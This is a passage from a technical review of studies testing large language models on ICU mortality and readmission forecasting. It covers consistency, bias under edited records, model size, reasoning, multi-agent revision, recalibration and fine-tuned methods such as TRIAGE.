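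Newer models' answers still vary between runs. In *ClinSeekAgent*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from 2026, five times on 1,800 questions about MIMIC-IV patients, including whether they would die. The overall score stayed between 57.3 and 57.8 out of 100. The answer was identical in all five runs for 75 percent of the questions, and for 71 percent when the model had to search the records itself. Some questions called for long lists of drugs or diagnoses, where complete agreement is harder than on a yes or no, and Wu and colleagues did not report agreement separately for the mortality questions. Their result confirms that many individual answers can change while the average score barely moves, but it does not give the error rate for forecasts of death.

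Consistency varies similarly in related tasks. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025) repeated each patient's medication review ten times and got highly consistent results for only 27 of 190 patients. *Test-Retest Reliability of Large Language Models and Their Concordance With Human Experts* compared several models at grading short clinical summaries. Claude gave the same grades in all five runs, while the much smaller Mistral 7B had a high intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) but weak exact agreement. Consistency therefore has to be measured for each model and task.

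Running the prompt several times and averaging the percentages, as Amacher and colleagues did with three runs in Basel, reduces random error. This error shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so five runs would reduce the 4.8 points above to 2.1. Averaging cannot correct an error that every run shares. If the wording or the examples make the model double the risk, the average of five runs will be stable but still twice as high as it should be.

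### Changing one detail of the record

A model that gives the same answer every time is useful only if its answer also changes when the patient's condition does. In *DeVisE*, Zurdo Tagliabue, Oss Boll and colleagues (2025) tested this with notes from 1,001 ICU patients in MIMIC-IV, keeping only what doctors knew at admission. They changed one item at a time, such as a heart rate from 89 to 120, left the rest of the note as it was, and compared the predicted probability of death before and after. They tested eight models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.3.

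In the full notes, changing a vital sign reversed the prediction of death or survival in 4.4 percent of cases on average, ranging from 0.6 percent for Meditron3, a medical model, to 15 percent for Llama 3.3. The predicted probability moved in the expected direction 67 percent of the time, compared with about half by chance. The researchers also wrote short versions of the notes containing only vital signs and demographic details. With these, the probability moved in the expected direction 88 percent of the time, and 22 percent of predictions reversed. The models evidently link a fast heart rate to higher risk, but a single number has less influence in a long note. A doctor who had read the whole history would also give it less weight, so some of the drop in influence is reasonable.

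The 67 percent probably understates how often the models responded sensibly. Zurdo Tagliabue and colleagues counted any move away from the normal range, in either direction, as a deterioration, and they set the upper limit of normal systolic blood pressure at 119. For someone in intensive care, a pressure of 130 is usually better than 92, but a model that lowered its risk estimate after such a rise would have been marked wrong. Blood pressure made up 44 percent of the changes to vital signs.

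A low reversal rate can also come from predicting survival for nearly every patient, which makes a model stable but useless. On the short notes, the open model GPT-OSS-120B reversed only 1.6 percent of its predictions, the lowest rate of the eight models, and was right 93 percent of the time. But 93 percent of the patients survived, and its other scores match those of a model that predicts survival for nearly everyone.

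Irrelevant details can change an LLM's risk estimates. In *Reliability Auditing for Downstream LLM tasks in Psychiatry*, Panda, Bose and Joshi (2026) asked four LLMs for the risk that each of 50 invented psychiatric patients would need hospital care. They then added up to 50 irrelevant facts to each profile, such as eye colour and whether the person liked chocolate, and averaged five runs each time to reduce random variation. GPT-4o mini's estimates drifted further from their starting values as facts were added, under all four prompts. Estimates from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.3 drifted with some prompts, while Gemini 2.5 Flash showed no reliable effect with most prompts, although the abstract reports instability in every model. Because the patients were invented, the experiment cannot show whether the forecasts became less accurate. It is still a reason for caution with ICU records, which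 contain a lot of text that has no bearing on survival.

More seriously, when Zurdo Tagliabue and colleagues changed only the patient's recorded sex or ethnicity, up to 23 percent of length-of-stay predictions moved to a different category, depending on the model. Where the effects were statistically significant, most models predicted longer stays for Black patients and shorter ones for women and for White, Asian and Pacific patients. Because the rest of each note was identical, differences in how ill the patients were cannot explain these effects, as they might in a comparison of real patient groups. The average shifts were small, and many of the changes must have come from patients near the border between two categories, since the models chose the right one of four categories only 29 percent of the time. The researchers published these demographic results for length of stay but not for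 death, so it remains untested in these notes whether the same edits would change predictions of survival.

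## Model size, reasoning modes and the reasons models give

A hospital can run a small model on its own computers or pay for access to a large one. Many models can either answer at once or reason through the case at length first. In published tests, large models predict better than small ones mainly when the input is a table of numbers. The evidence that longer reasoning improves predictions of death is much weaker.

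### Small and large models

A model's size is its number of parameters, the internal values that training adjusts. Zhan and colleagues compared how well two sizes of the same model predicted deaths among cancer patients after they left hospital. Using only the discharge summary, Qwen3-8B (8 billion parameters) reached an average AUROC of 0.858, and Qwen3-32B (32 billion) reached 0.871. The researchers ran the larger model in a compressed form that saves memory, which may have slightly reduced its accuracy.

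Quadrupling the size therefore added 0.013, less than half the 0.030 gained by giving the smaller model a clearer question. A simple classifier trained on Qwen3-8B's internal numbers reached 0.868, so the smaller model already held most of the information behind the larger one's answers. A classifier based only on word counts, trained separately for each cancer on 264 to 1,733 records, came within about 0.014 of Qwen3-8B. These very different methods scored similarly, so the content of the notes is probably what limits performance.

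The larger model was less affected by distracting information. Adding five similar patients to the prompt lowered its AUROC by 0.022, compared with 0.034 for the smaller model. Adding five random patients lowered it by 0.013, compared with 0.043 for the smaller model.

The benchmark by Zhu and colleagues covers a much wider range of sizes, though the models come from different developers. The AUROCs below are from the benchmark's earlier version, with the plainest prompt for each task.

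| Model | Parameters | Death, discharge summary | Readmission, discharge summary | Death, MIMIC-IV structured data | Death, COVID-19 structured data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 4 billion | 0.966 | 0.852 | 0.635 | 0.656 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7 billion | 0.884 | 0.773 | 0.707 | 0.730 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 0.971 | 0.873 | 0.781 | 0.896 |
| GPT-4o | Undisclosed | 0.940 | 0.759 | 0.770 | 0.968 |

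On the discharge summaries, Gemma came close to DeepSeek-V3, a model nearly 170 times its size. The results for death are weak evidence because the summaries reveal the outcome, but Gemma also came close on readmission. Qwen2.5-7B is larger than Gemma and did worse on both text tasks, so size does not explain the gap between those two.

The gaps are much wider on structured data. The COVID-19 test set is more informative than the MIMIC-IV set because it contained 91 deaths, compared with 17. Gemma's AUROC on the COVID-19 set was 0.24 lower than DeepSeek-V3's and 0.31 lower than GPT-4o's. A discharge summary contains a doctor's account of which findings mattered, but a model given a table of laboratory values has to work out which numbers are abnormal and whether they are getting worse, which small models seem to do badly.

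A hospital that wants to keep its records on site might therefore lose little by using a small model on written notes. But the high scores that Zhu and colleagues highlight for first-day notes, the input closest to what a real forecast would use, all came from large models.

### Missing answers

Some models do not return a usable forecast. Zhu and colleagues found that GPT-2 and several medical models, including BioGPT and Meditron, largely failed to follow the instructions, and left them out of the prompted results. The small models that remain are the more capable ones, so the tables make small models as a group look better than they are.

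Other models answered most but not all requests. When an answer had a minor formatting error, such as a missing comma, the researchers corrected it by hand. When an answer contained no forecast, they entered a risk of 50 percent to stand for a guess, although that is a high risk for a test set in which 17 of 200 patients died.

This rule can also hide how often a model fails. If answers go missing at random, the AUROC becomes

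AUROC with gaps = (1 − f)² × A + f(1 − f) × (sensitivity + specificity) + f²/2

Here f is the share of patients without a forecast and A is the AUROC for the others. Sensitivity and specificity are the values at a threshold of 50 percent. For example, if a model had an AUROC of 0.85, a sensitivity of 75 percent and a specificity of 78 percent, and one patient in five had no forecast, its AUROC would fall only slightly, to 0.81.

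GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 almost always gave a valid answer. HuatuoGPT-o1-7B and Gemma-3-4B failed to do so more often, though a better prompt often greatly reduced their failures. Some failures occurred because a model reached its output limit before giving a forecast, which is especially likely for models that write long reasoning.

### Extra training in medicine or reasoning

Two of the 7-billion-parameter models descend from the Qwen2.5 family, so comparing them with Qwen2.5-7B may show how further training affects a small LLM. The developers of HuatuoGPT-o1-7B trained Qwen2.5-7B to reason through medical exam questions. DeepSeek made DeepSeek-R1-7B by training a mathematical version of Qwen2.5 on reasoning written by its large model, R1. Zhu and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B and both of these models with a prompt, then fine-tuned all three on data from 8,750 patients with known outcomes.

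| AUROC, MIMIC-IV | Qwen2.5-7B | HuatuoGPT-o1-7B | DeepSeek-R1-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death, discharge summary, prompt only | 0.884 | 0.838 | 0.832 |
| Death, discharge summary, fine-tuned | 0.890 | 0.882 | 0.873 |
| Readmission, discharge summary, prompt only | 0.773 | 0.673 | 0.617 |
| Readmission, discharge summary, fine-tuned | 0.758 | 0.778 | 0.745 |
| Death, structured data, prompt only | 0.707 | 0.732 | 0.536 |

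With a prompt alone, both specialised models did worse than ordinary Qwen on the discharge summaries. HuatuoGPT-o1 did slightly better than Qwen at predicting death from structured data and on the COVID-19 patients (0.777 against 0.730). Because there were so few deaths, only the widest gaps in the table, between Qwen2.5-7B and DeepSeek-R1-7B on readmission and structured data, are unlikely to be due to chance.

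After fine-tuning, the three models performed almost equally well. They seem to have kept much the same information about the patients, and the extra training had mostly made them worse at turning it into an answer. OpenBioLLM-8B, another medical model, shows the same pattern, with an AUROC for readmission of 0.585 when prompted and 0.772 after fine-tuning.

Zhu and colleagues conclude that medically fine-tuned models may forecast no better than general-purpose ones. Their data support this for small models from 2024 and early 2025. Developers have since built models specifically for intensive care. *Critical Care–Specific vs General-Purpose Large Language Models* (2026) compared one such model with general-purpose models at one hospital in Shenzhen, but it tested diagnosis, and a model that diagnoses well can still forecast badly.

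### Prompted steps and trained reasoning

Researchers use "reasoning" to mean three things. In chain-of-thought prompting, the user instructs the model to write out its steps. In a reasoning mode, the model does this without such an instruction, because its developer trained it by reinforcing long working that ended in a correct answer. In a multi-agent system, several instances of a model with different roles comment on a forecast and revise it.

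The best evidence on prompting models to reason in steps in intensive care is an experiment by Kuo and colleagues, in which this prompting barely changed the ranking of patients but reduced the number of alarms. Comparing DeepSeek-V3 with DeepSeek-R1 helps show the effect of training a model to reason. Both have 671 billion parameters, and DeepSeek made R1 by training the base version of V3 to reason. Zhu and colleagues encouraged every model to write out its thinking, so V3 also produced steps, and the two differ mainly in their training. For structured data, they also tried a fuller prompt with normal ranges and example cases.

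| AUROC | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Death, discharge summary | 0.971 | 0.976 |
| Readmission, discharge summary | 0.873 | 0.582 |
| Death, MIMIC-IV structured data, plain prompt | 0.781 | 0.737 |
| Death, MIMIC-IV structured data, fuller prompt | 0.769 | 0.840 |
| Readmission, structured data, plain prompt | 0.667 | 0.653 |
| Readmission, structured data, fuller prompt | 0.627 | 0.739 |
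| Death, COVID-19 data, plain prompt | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Death, COVID-19 data, fuller prompt | 0.897 | 0.856 |

R1 and V3 each do better in four of the eight rows. Most of the gaps could be due to chance, because the MIMIC-IV test sets had only 17 deaths and 53 readmissions. R1 did better than V3 on MIMIC-IV when the prompt included normal ranges and examples, but the same kind of prompt made R1's predictions worse on the COVID-19 data, so it is unclear whether R1 makes better use of this information.

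The gap in the second row is far too large to be chance, but it could be explained if the benchmark counted the 17 patients who had died in hospital as readmitted. A model that reasons literally from a summary recording a death will put the risk of readmission near zero. If R1 put those 17 patients at the bottom and ranked the other 36 counted as readmitted with an AUROC of 0.86, its overall score would be 36/53 × 0.86, or 0.58, almost exactly its actual score. R1's score did not collapse in this way with structured data, where no sentence states that the patient died. If this explanation is right, R1's predictions for those 17 patients were correct but were scored as errors.

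The published version of the benchmark added DeepSeek-V3.1, which can run with or without its thinking mode. Zhu and colleagues highlight an AUROC of 0.884 with thinking on forecasts from first-day notes, and 0.979 without thinking on discharge summaries. Because the tasks differ, the lower figure with thinking is not evidence that thinking harms performance.

It is also unclear whether GPT-5's result of 0.898 on first-day notes came from a reasoning model. The researchers list the model as GPT-5 with high reasoning effort, but the version name they give, gpt-5-chat-latest, was OpenAI's name for the version that answers without extended reasoning.

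A separate test on 300 patients seems to favour reasoning models. DeepSeek-R1 classified readmission risk correctly for 72.6 percent of patients and OpenAI's o3 for 70.6 percent, compared with 33 to 41 percent for ChatGPT-4, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.1. But the reasoning models were also newer and came partly from other developers, and each model ran only once. Percent correct is also a poor measure, because a difference in how readily the models classify patients as high risk could produce the gap, as it did between prompts in the cancer experiment. The advantage was much smaller for assigning diagnosis codes, where o3 got 45.3 percent right and Llama 3.1 got 42.6 percent.

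A cleaner experiment would run one model on the same ICU patients at several levels of reasoning effort and compare the ranking and calibration. ICU researchers do not yet seem to have published one.

### Why a forecast differs from an exam question

*Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* (2025) points out that developers have demonstrated large gains from reasoning modes mainly on mathematics, programming and artificial reasoning tests, and much less on clinical text. In the non-clinical tests, and in most medical exam questions, the answer is fixed and the question contains the information a good solver needs to find it. Longer reasoning gives a model more chances to try an approach, detect a contradiction and start again.

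A patient's record from the first day in intensive care cannot show whether the patient will catch pneumonia from the ventilator a week later, or what the family will decide about further treatment. Two patients with identical records can therefore have different outcomes, and no amount of reasoning about the records can predict which patient will have which outcome.

The Brier score makes this limit precise. Suppose that a share p of all patients with a certain record die, and a model gives them a risk of q. The average squared error is then

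(q − p)² + p(1 − p)

Better reasoning can bring q closer to p and reduce the first term to zero, but it does not change the second term. Model A, the perfectly calibrated model in the invented unit of 1,000 patients, had a first term of zero in every group, so its entire Brier score of 0.116 came from the second term. If the only information available were which of the four groups each patient belonged to, no amount of reasoning could improve on that score or on the AUROC of 0.76.

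Real records contain more than four groups' worth of information, and reasoning may help to extract it. A reasoning model might detect that the dose of a blood pressure drug has doubled since the morning, calculate that urine output is low for the patient's weight, and link both to a rising lactate. A model that answers immediately could miss the combination. Reasoning should therefore help most with long, disorganised records and least with a short list of facts chosen by a doctor, such as the 18 items that Kuo and colleagues gave ChatGPT.

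Reasoning can also make a model's risk estimates less accurate. Written reasoning tends to build towards a conclusion, so a model that has just written three paragraphs on why a patient is likely to die may then give a higher risk than the evidence supports. The problem is greater when researchers use the probability of the word "yes" as the risk, because after a firm conclusion the model assigns nearly all the probability to one answer. This does no harm in an exam, where the grader looks only at which answer the model chose.

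### Agents that revise a forecast

Developers of multi-agent systems hope that reviewing a first forecast will catch its mistakes. *AI swarms overestimate ICU mortality risk* (Yesil, 2026) describes a medRxiv preprint from September 2026 that tested this on 1,607 encounters from eICU, an American multi-hospital database, and 1,607 from the ICU-2012 dataset. Specialist agents reviewed each patient's risk of death and could update it. The researchers compared the results with those of a simpler system that combined the agents' votes by a fixed rule.

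The agents revised 84 percent of the forecasts in eICU and 56 percent in ICU-2012, but this did not clearly improve how well the forecasts ranked patients. The average predicted risk rose by 8.1 percentage points in eICU and 5.4 in ICU-2012. If the other forecasts did not change, the revised ones rose by an average of about 9.6 points in both datasets, so the larger overall rise in eICU came from more frequent revisions.

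Revisions moved 761 forecasts across the threshold for predicting death, 757 of them from predicted survival to predicted death. If that count covers both datasets, the predicted outcome changed for nearly a quarter of all encounters. The revised risks were not necessarily too high, because the first forecasts could have been too low. But a shift of this size matters for any hospital that uses the percentages. In a unit where 16 percent of patients die and the forecasts are right on average, adding 8 percentage points to each forecast would lower the standardised mortality ratio from 1 to 0.67.

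The revised forecasts also came with longer arguments, which listed on average 1.26 more pieces of supporting evidence than those of the fixed-vote forecasts in eICU and 0.55 more in ICU-2012. The share that mentioned opposing evidence was 21.6 percentage points lower in eICU and 7.5 points lower in ICU-2012, and the revised forecasts contained slightly more unsupported claims. Revision took nearly twice as long as fixed voting in eICU and about one and a half times as long in ICU-2012.

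Yesil compares this to confirmation bias, the human tendency to look for support for existing beliefs. The division of work could be a simpler explanation. Almost every ICU patient has abnormal values in several organ systems, so an agent assigned to one organ, such as the heart or the kidneys, will find something wrong with it. If no agent is assigned to list reasons why the patient might survive, each round of comments adds to the case for predicting death.

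Adding agents also brings less new information than adding doctors would, if all the agents run on the same model. Averaging n forecasts reduces the variance of their errors to

ρ + (1 − ρ)/n

times that of a single forecast, where ρ is the correlation between the errors. Five forecasters with unrelated errors would have an average error 45 percent as large as one forecaster's. With a correlation of 0.8, the figure is 92 percent. Agents that read each other's arguments before revising will probably agree more closely than agents that vote separately, which raises ρ further. Another evaluation, on large sets of hospital records, also found that a single agent predicted clinical risk better than simple teams of agents.

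In the September preprint, letting agents discuss a forecast changed many decisions without improving the ranking. This does not rule out that a team might do better if its agents had different information, for instance if one read the scans and another the nursing notes, or if one had to argue for survival.

### What doctors found in the explanations

Unlike a points score, an LLM can explain its forecast in ordinary sentences. Zhu and colleagues asked five clinicians with expertise in internal and critical care medicine to score such explanations from 1 to 5. They drew 25 random cases for each of four tasks (predicting death and readmission, each from structured data and from discharge summaries) and used the explanations from the best LLM for each task. The clinicians saw the patient's data, the model's full answer and the true outcome.

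| Task | Accuracy and safety | Reasoning and completeness | Clarity and usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death, structured data | 3.41 | 4.14 | 4.03 |
| Readmission, structured data | 3.60 | 4.30 | 4.05 |
| Death, discharge summary | 4.30 | 4.60 | 4.65 |
| Readmission, discharge summary | 2.80 | 3.93 | 3.13 |

The clinicians gave the highest scores to explanations of deaths that the discharge summary had already revealed, where good reasons are easy to give. Otherwise, the scores did not match the accuracy of the forecasts. For readmission, the clinicians preferred explanations based on structured data, although the best AUROC for an LLM on that task in the earlier tables was 0.739. They gave the lowest scores to explanations based on discharge summaries, where the best model reached 0.876. The strange definition of readmission may have contributed, since a good forecast under it could require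 reasons that make no medical sense.

The clinicians also marked specific errors. Of the 100 cases, 15 were correct alarms, 24 were correct reassurances, 60 were false alarms and one was a missed case. The best LLMs therefore raised an alarm for 75 patients, and only one alarm in five was right. Across all four tasks, their sensitivity was 94 percent and their specificity was 29 percent. The models had high AUROCs on some of these tasks, so much of the problem must lie in the percentages they gave and the threshold the researchers applied to them.

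In 17 of the 60 false alarms (28 percent), at least one clinician found a wrong or invented fact, such as an illness the patient did not have. With 60 cases, the true share could be from about 18 to 41 percent. The clinicians found no such errors in the 39 correct forecasts. These errors may well have caused some of the false alarms, but the clinicians knew each patient's outcome, and people who know that a forecast was wrong tend to search its reasoning harder.

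The true error rates could also be higher than the reported ones, because some explanations may never have been checked. Five clinicians rated 20 cases each, which gives 100 ratings, or one per case on average. But Zhu and colleagues also report how well the clinicians agreed with one another, which requires several ratings of the same case. If some cases had several ratings, others may have had none, and an unchecked explanation would count as free of errors.

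Zhu and colleagues also describe a typical fault behind missed cases, in which the models identified the right risk factors but gave too little weight to their combined effect, and so dangerously underestimated the risk. This may be true, and the fault would matter a great deal, but the sample contained only one missed case, which is too few to establish a pattern.

The clinicians marked no errors in the explanations for at least 33 of the 60 false alarms, even though they knew the forecasts had turned out wrong. The number is higher if some explanations had more than one kind of error. The clinicians did not mark flawed logic in any of the 60. A plausible explanation therefore gives little assurance that the patient will die. Nearly everyone in intensive care has several real reasons to be at risk, so a model can write an accurate and sensible case for death about a patient who later goes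 home.

An explanation is more useful for finding mistakes. A doctor who sees that a forecast is based on cirrhosis, and knows that the patient has no liver disease, can reject it. If doctors had checked all 75 alarms against the records and discarded the 17 with wrong facts, they would have kept every correct alarm and raised the share of correct alarms from 20 to 26 percent. But checking takes time, and 43 false alarms would have remained.

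Zhu and colleagues take the high ratings as support for asking for reasoning. Their study did not compare forecasts made with and without reasons, so it cannot show that writing the reasons improved the forecasts. The ratings also cannot show that the model based its forecast on the reasons it gave. A model may cite a high lactate but base its percentage mainly on the patient's age. Researchers can test this by changing the lactate in the record and asking again, as Zurdo Tagliabue and colleagues did with vital signs.

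### Which models researchers have tested

By December 2026, the models that had been tested on ICU patients were well behind those doctors could use. Among studies that name the model version and report how well it ranked patients by risk of death, the latest OpenAI model is GPT-5.3 Instant, which Kuo and colleagues used in March 2026. The latest DeepSeek model is V3.1, which Zhu and colleagues ran in September 2025, and the latest Anthropic model is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Wang, You and colleagues included in their first-day comparison.

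Researchers have tried some later models on related tasks. Ay and colleagues used GPT-5.5 Thinking to predict a complication of bleeding around the brain. Wu and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol on questions about death, but mixed these with questions about drugs and diagnoses. Li ran DeepSeek-V4-Flash on patients with arthritis. None of these studies covers any developer's strongest models as of December 2026.

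Part of the delay comes from publishing. Zhu and colleagues finished their last runs in September 2025, and their article appeared in April 2026. Hospital studies also need ethical approval and a secure way to send patient data to the model.

Newer models will probably rank patients better, at least on some tasks. In the benchmark, GPT-5 made better predictions from discharge summaries than GPT-4o, with an AUROC of 0.863 versus 0.759 for readmission and 0.976 versus 0.940 for death. The gain for readmission is too large to be explained by chance. Newer models did not always score higher, however. On first-day notes, DeepSeek-V3.1 with thinking scored slightly below the older DeepSeek-R1, though 20 deaths are too few to establish which is better. GPT-4o with example cases also predicted death from structured data better than GPT-5.

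A poor result from GPT-4 in 2023 is therefore weak evidence of how well a current model can handle a long, complicated record. Calibration may improve more slowly, because a stronger model may have more information about typical death rates but not about the hospital's own.

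## Combining language models with trained risk models

A hospital's records of past patients' outcomes contain the information about local death rates that an LLM lacks. Researchers have combined the two by recalibrating the LLM's risks on local patients, using the LLM to summarise records for another model, fine-tuning the LLM on known outcomes, or having a trained model make the forecast and the LLM explain it. All of these methods need outcome data, so they lose the main convenience of prompting. A hospital with such data could instead train XGBoost, which ranked patients by risk better than ChatGPT in the study by Kuo and colleagues, so including an LLM is worthwhile only if it improves accuracy or provides a useful explanation.

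### Recalibrating the LLM's risks

Recalibration changes neither the LLM nor the prompt. The hospital runs the prompt on past patients, compares the predicted risks with what happened, and fits a formula that converts each predicted risk into a corrected one. A common choice is

log-odds of the corrected risk = a + b × (log-odds of the LLM's risk)

where the log-odds of a risk p is ln(p / (1 − p)). The constant a moves all the risks up or down, and b spreads them out or pulls them together. If the fit gave a = −1.5 and b = 0.6, a risk of 90 percent from the LLM would become 45 percent, 50 percent would become 18 percent, and 10 percent would become 6 percent.

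As long as b is positive, recalibration keeps the patients in the same order, so it improves only calibration. Perfect recalibration would turn model B, the invented model that doubled every risk, into model A and lower its Brier score from 0.160 to 0.116. The method suits results like GPT-5's in Kumamoto, where the model ranked patients well but its risk percentages were wrong.

A few hundred past patients are enough to correct large errors in predicted risk. If 32 of 200 patients died, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true death rate runs from about 11 to 21 percent. A correction based on those patients would fix a model that doubles every risk, but it could still be wrong by several percentage points.

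Recalibration cannot separate patients if the LLM gave them the same risk. Jang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *TRIAGE*, examined how often this happens with OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b in 3,228 MIMIC-III patients. When the model stated a risk without reasoning first, seven values made up 75 percent of its answers, whereas the probability it gave to the answer token took 1,375 different values. But when the model reasoned before answering, it gave its chosen answer a probability of at least 99.98 percent for every patient. Recalibrating such scores can do little more than assign one corrected risk to everyone predicted to die and another to everyone predicted to survive.

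The formula also works for only one model version and one prompt. Rewording the instruction nearly halved Qwen's predicted deaths in the cancer experiment, so a formula fitted to the old wording would have been badly wrong for the new one. An update by the model's developer could have the same effect without the hospital noticing.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives each patient a set of possible outcomes, which can be "death", "survival" or both, without changing the predicted percentage. The hospital chooses how often the set should contain the true outcome and uses data from past patients to find the cut-off that achieves this.

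Suppose a hospital wants the prediction set to include the true outcome for 80 percent of patients, and it has nine past patients to calibrate on. For these patients, the LLM gave the wrong outcome probabilities of 5, 10, 15, 20, 30, 40, 55, 70 and 90 percent, in ascending order. The cut-off is the value in position (9 + 1) × 0.8 = 8, which is 70 percent. The set for a new patient therefore includes any outcome to which the LLM gives at least 30 percent. For a patient with an 85 percent risk of death, the set contains only death, because survival has a probability of 15 percent. It contains both outcomes for a patient with a 60 percent risk.

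The guarantee follows from how the patients' values rank. If the new patient comes from the same population as the other nine, the new patient's value is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the ranking. In eight of those places, it is no higher than the cut-off, so the set contains the true outcome. The guarantee holds on average across patients, but not specifically for those who die, those over 80 or any particular person.

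Shah-Mohammadi and colleagues used half of their patients to set the cut-off and half to test it. Their GPT-4o forecasts missed the coverage target for survivors. The method's confident forecasts, in which it gave a single answer, were poor. It gave a single answer for 20.1 percent of survivors. That answer was wrongly "death" for 18.9 percent of all survivors and correctly "survival" for only about 1 percent.

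Deaths were less common in the full cohort than in the balanced test sample. If the method behaved the same way in the full cohort, about 750 of every 1,000 patients would get both answers, 240 would get "death" alone and 10 would get "survival" alone. Only about 88 of the 240 would die, so a doctor who took "death" alone as a certain prediction would be wrong about nearly two in three of them.

Overall coverage in the full cohort would also fall to about 85 percent, below the target, because survivors are more common there and the method covers them less well. A different mix of patients can therefore break the guarantee even if GPT-4o and the cut-off stay the same. A change in care can also break it. If a new treatment saves patients who would once have died, the same warning signs in the notes will more often precede survival, and the old cut-off will no longer give the target coverage.

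Shah-Mohammadi and colleagues suggest separate cut-offs for death and survival, which would guarantee the chosen rate in each group, but each cut-off would then be based on fewer past patients. Neither form of conformal prediction makes the LLM more accurate, though it can show a hospital how rarely the LLM's forecasts are clear enough to use.

### Summaries as input for another model

Trained models such as XGBoost take numbers as input, so an LLM could condense long notes into a form they can use. Liu, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *A real-world feasibility evaluation of LLM-based clinical prediction*, tested this in emergency departments at Weill Cornell in New York and Vanderbilt in Nashville. They predicted which patients sent home would return within nine days and be admitted. Such admissions followed 1,247 of 100,000 sampled visits at Weill Cornell and 106 of 10,000 at Vanderbilt.

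An LLM (Gemini 2.5 Flash at Weill Cornell, GPT-5 mini at Vanderbilt) first summarized how ill each patient was from the notes and structured data. The researchers then tested two ways of using the summary. In one, they converted it into numbers for CatBoost. In the other, they gave it back to the LLM with the structured data and used the probability the LLM assigned to "yes" as the risk. In some runs, they also gave the LLM examples of similar past patients with known outcomes.

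| AUROC | Weill Cornell | Vanderbilt |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, structured data | 0.691 | 0.799 |
| CatBoost, structured data | 0.723 | 0.720 |
| CatBoost, structured data and raw notes | 0.666 | 0.765 |
| CatBoost, structured data and LLM summary | 0.720 | 0.677 |
| Best LLM set-up, structured data and LLM summary | 0.746 | 0.789 |

The summaries did not help CatBoost at either hospital. At Vanderbilt, the raw notes improved its forecasts, while the summaries made them worse. Converting the text into numbers may have lost information, so other methods, such as having the LLM fill in a fixed list of findings, might still help.

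The LLM's own forecast from the summary beat CatBoost at Weill Cornell by 0.023 (p = 0.044). This is weak evidence, because the researchers tried two LLMs with different numbers of examples and compared the best result with CatBoost. At Vanderbilt, logistic regression did about as well as the LLM, but there were only 106 return admissions, so the study could have missed a real difference. Liu and colleagues suggest that Vanderbilt's structured data already held most of the useful information, which left less for the notes to add.

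Showing Gemini example patients raised its AUROC at Weill Cornell from 0.703 to 0.746, whereas showing Qwen similar patients made its forecasts worse in the cancer experiment. One likely reason is that Liu and colleagues always showed equal numbers of patients who did and did not return, so the mix of outcomes could not raise or lower the forecast as it did with Qwen.

About 24 percent of Gemini's summaries contained at least one clinical fact, usually a diagnosis, that the researchers' software could not match to the record. A model that receives the summary as input cannot catch such an error the way a doctor reading it can. Liu and colleagues did not test calibration.

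In intensive care, the evidence on LLM summaries comes from summaries of measurements rather than notes. Jang and colleagues tested Record2Vec, which trains a classifier on an LLM's summary of the measurements, and TimeCAP, which combines LLM text with the measurements themselves. Averaged over four sets of ICU patients, the AUROC for death was 0.765 for Record2Vec and 0.851 for TimeCAP. GRU-D, a 2018 neural network that uses only the measurements, reached 0.859. Rewriting the measurements as prose therefore added no accuracy, and the model that used only the prose did much worse.

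*LLM4EHR* (Li, Capstick and colleagues, 2026) shows that text can still help a model whose inputs are numbers. The researchers used a small medical language model, with 150 million parameters, only during training. It turns text into numbers but cannot answer questions. For every five hours in the ICU, software wrote a short list of the patient's treatments, including drugs, infusions and oxygen settings, with a summary of the measurements. The language model converted this text into numbers, and the researchers trained a second network to produce similar numbers from the measurements alone. They then trained a simple final layer on known outcomes. At the bedside, the system would need only the measurements.

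On 5,096 MIMIC-IV patients, LLM4EHR predicted death in hospital from the first 48 hours of data with an AUROC of 0.870, compared with 0.841 for XGBoost and 0.850 for GRU-D. Without the language model, the same network scored 0.847, so the text added 0.023. Most of that gain disappeared when Li and colleagues replaced the medical language model with the general one it was based on (0.850), which suggests that medical vocabulary matters. But the lists also gave the network information about which treatments patients had received, and separating the effect of that information from the language model's contribution would require a test with plain treatment codes.

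LLM4EHR kept its advantage when the researchers retrained its final layer for a second dataset, with an AUROC of 0.856 against 0.827 for XGBoost. The main results do not include calibration. The model improves accuracy but produces no text, so it gives doctors no explanation.

### Fine-tuning a model to give risks and reasons

Jang and colleagues designed TRIAGE so that one LLM produces both a calibrated risk estimate and an explanation. The probabilities an LLM gives after reasoning can be extreme, and they traced this to one-sided arguments in the reasoning, which often ended with a verdict such as "this patient is likely to die".

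TRIAGE writes one set of reasons for survival and another for death, then immediately gives its answer. Its risk estimate is the probability it assigns to the token for death. To remove any effect of order, the system runs twice, switching which set comes first, and averages the two risks.

The researchers trained it in two stages, starting from Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters. In the first stage, a larger LLM wrote reasons why each training patient might die and why they might survive, using only findings in the patient's record. The researchers then fine-tuned Qwen on these reasons followed by the true outcome. In the second stage, Qwen wrote its own reasons and received a higher reward when it assigned clearly higher risks to patients who died than to survivors in the same batch. The researchers also trained it directly on the final answer.

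They tested TRIAGE on one sepsis task and on predicting death in hospital in four datasets: MIMIC-III, MIMIC-IV, eICU and P12, a public set of 11,988 ICU patients from a 2012 competition. The inputs were measurements from the first 48 hours. The table gives averages over the four mortality datasets.

| | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, prompt only | 0.690 | 0.359 |
| gpt-oss-120b, prompt only | 0.770 | 0.171 |
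| TimeCAP | 0.851 | 0.164 |
| TRIAGE after the first stage | 0.863 | 0.150 |
| TRIAGE after both stages | 0.868 | 0.087 |
| STraTS, a network trained on the measurements | 0.866 | Not reported |
| Average risk for every patient | 0.5 | 0.124 |

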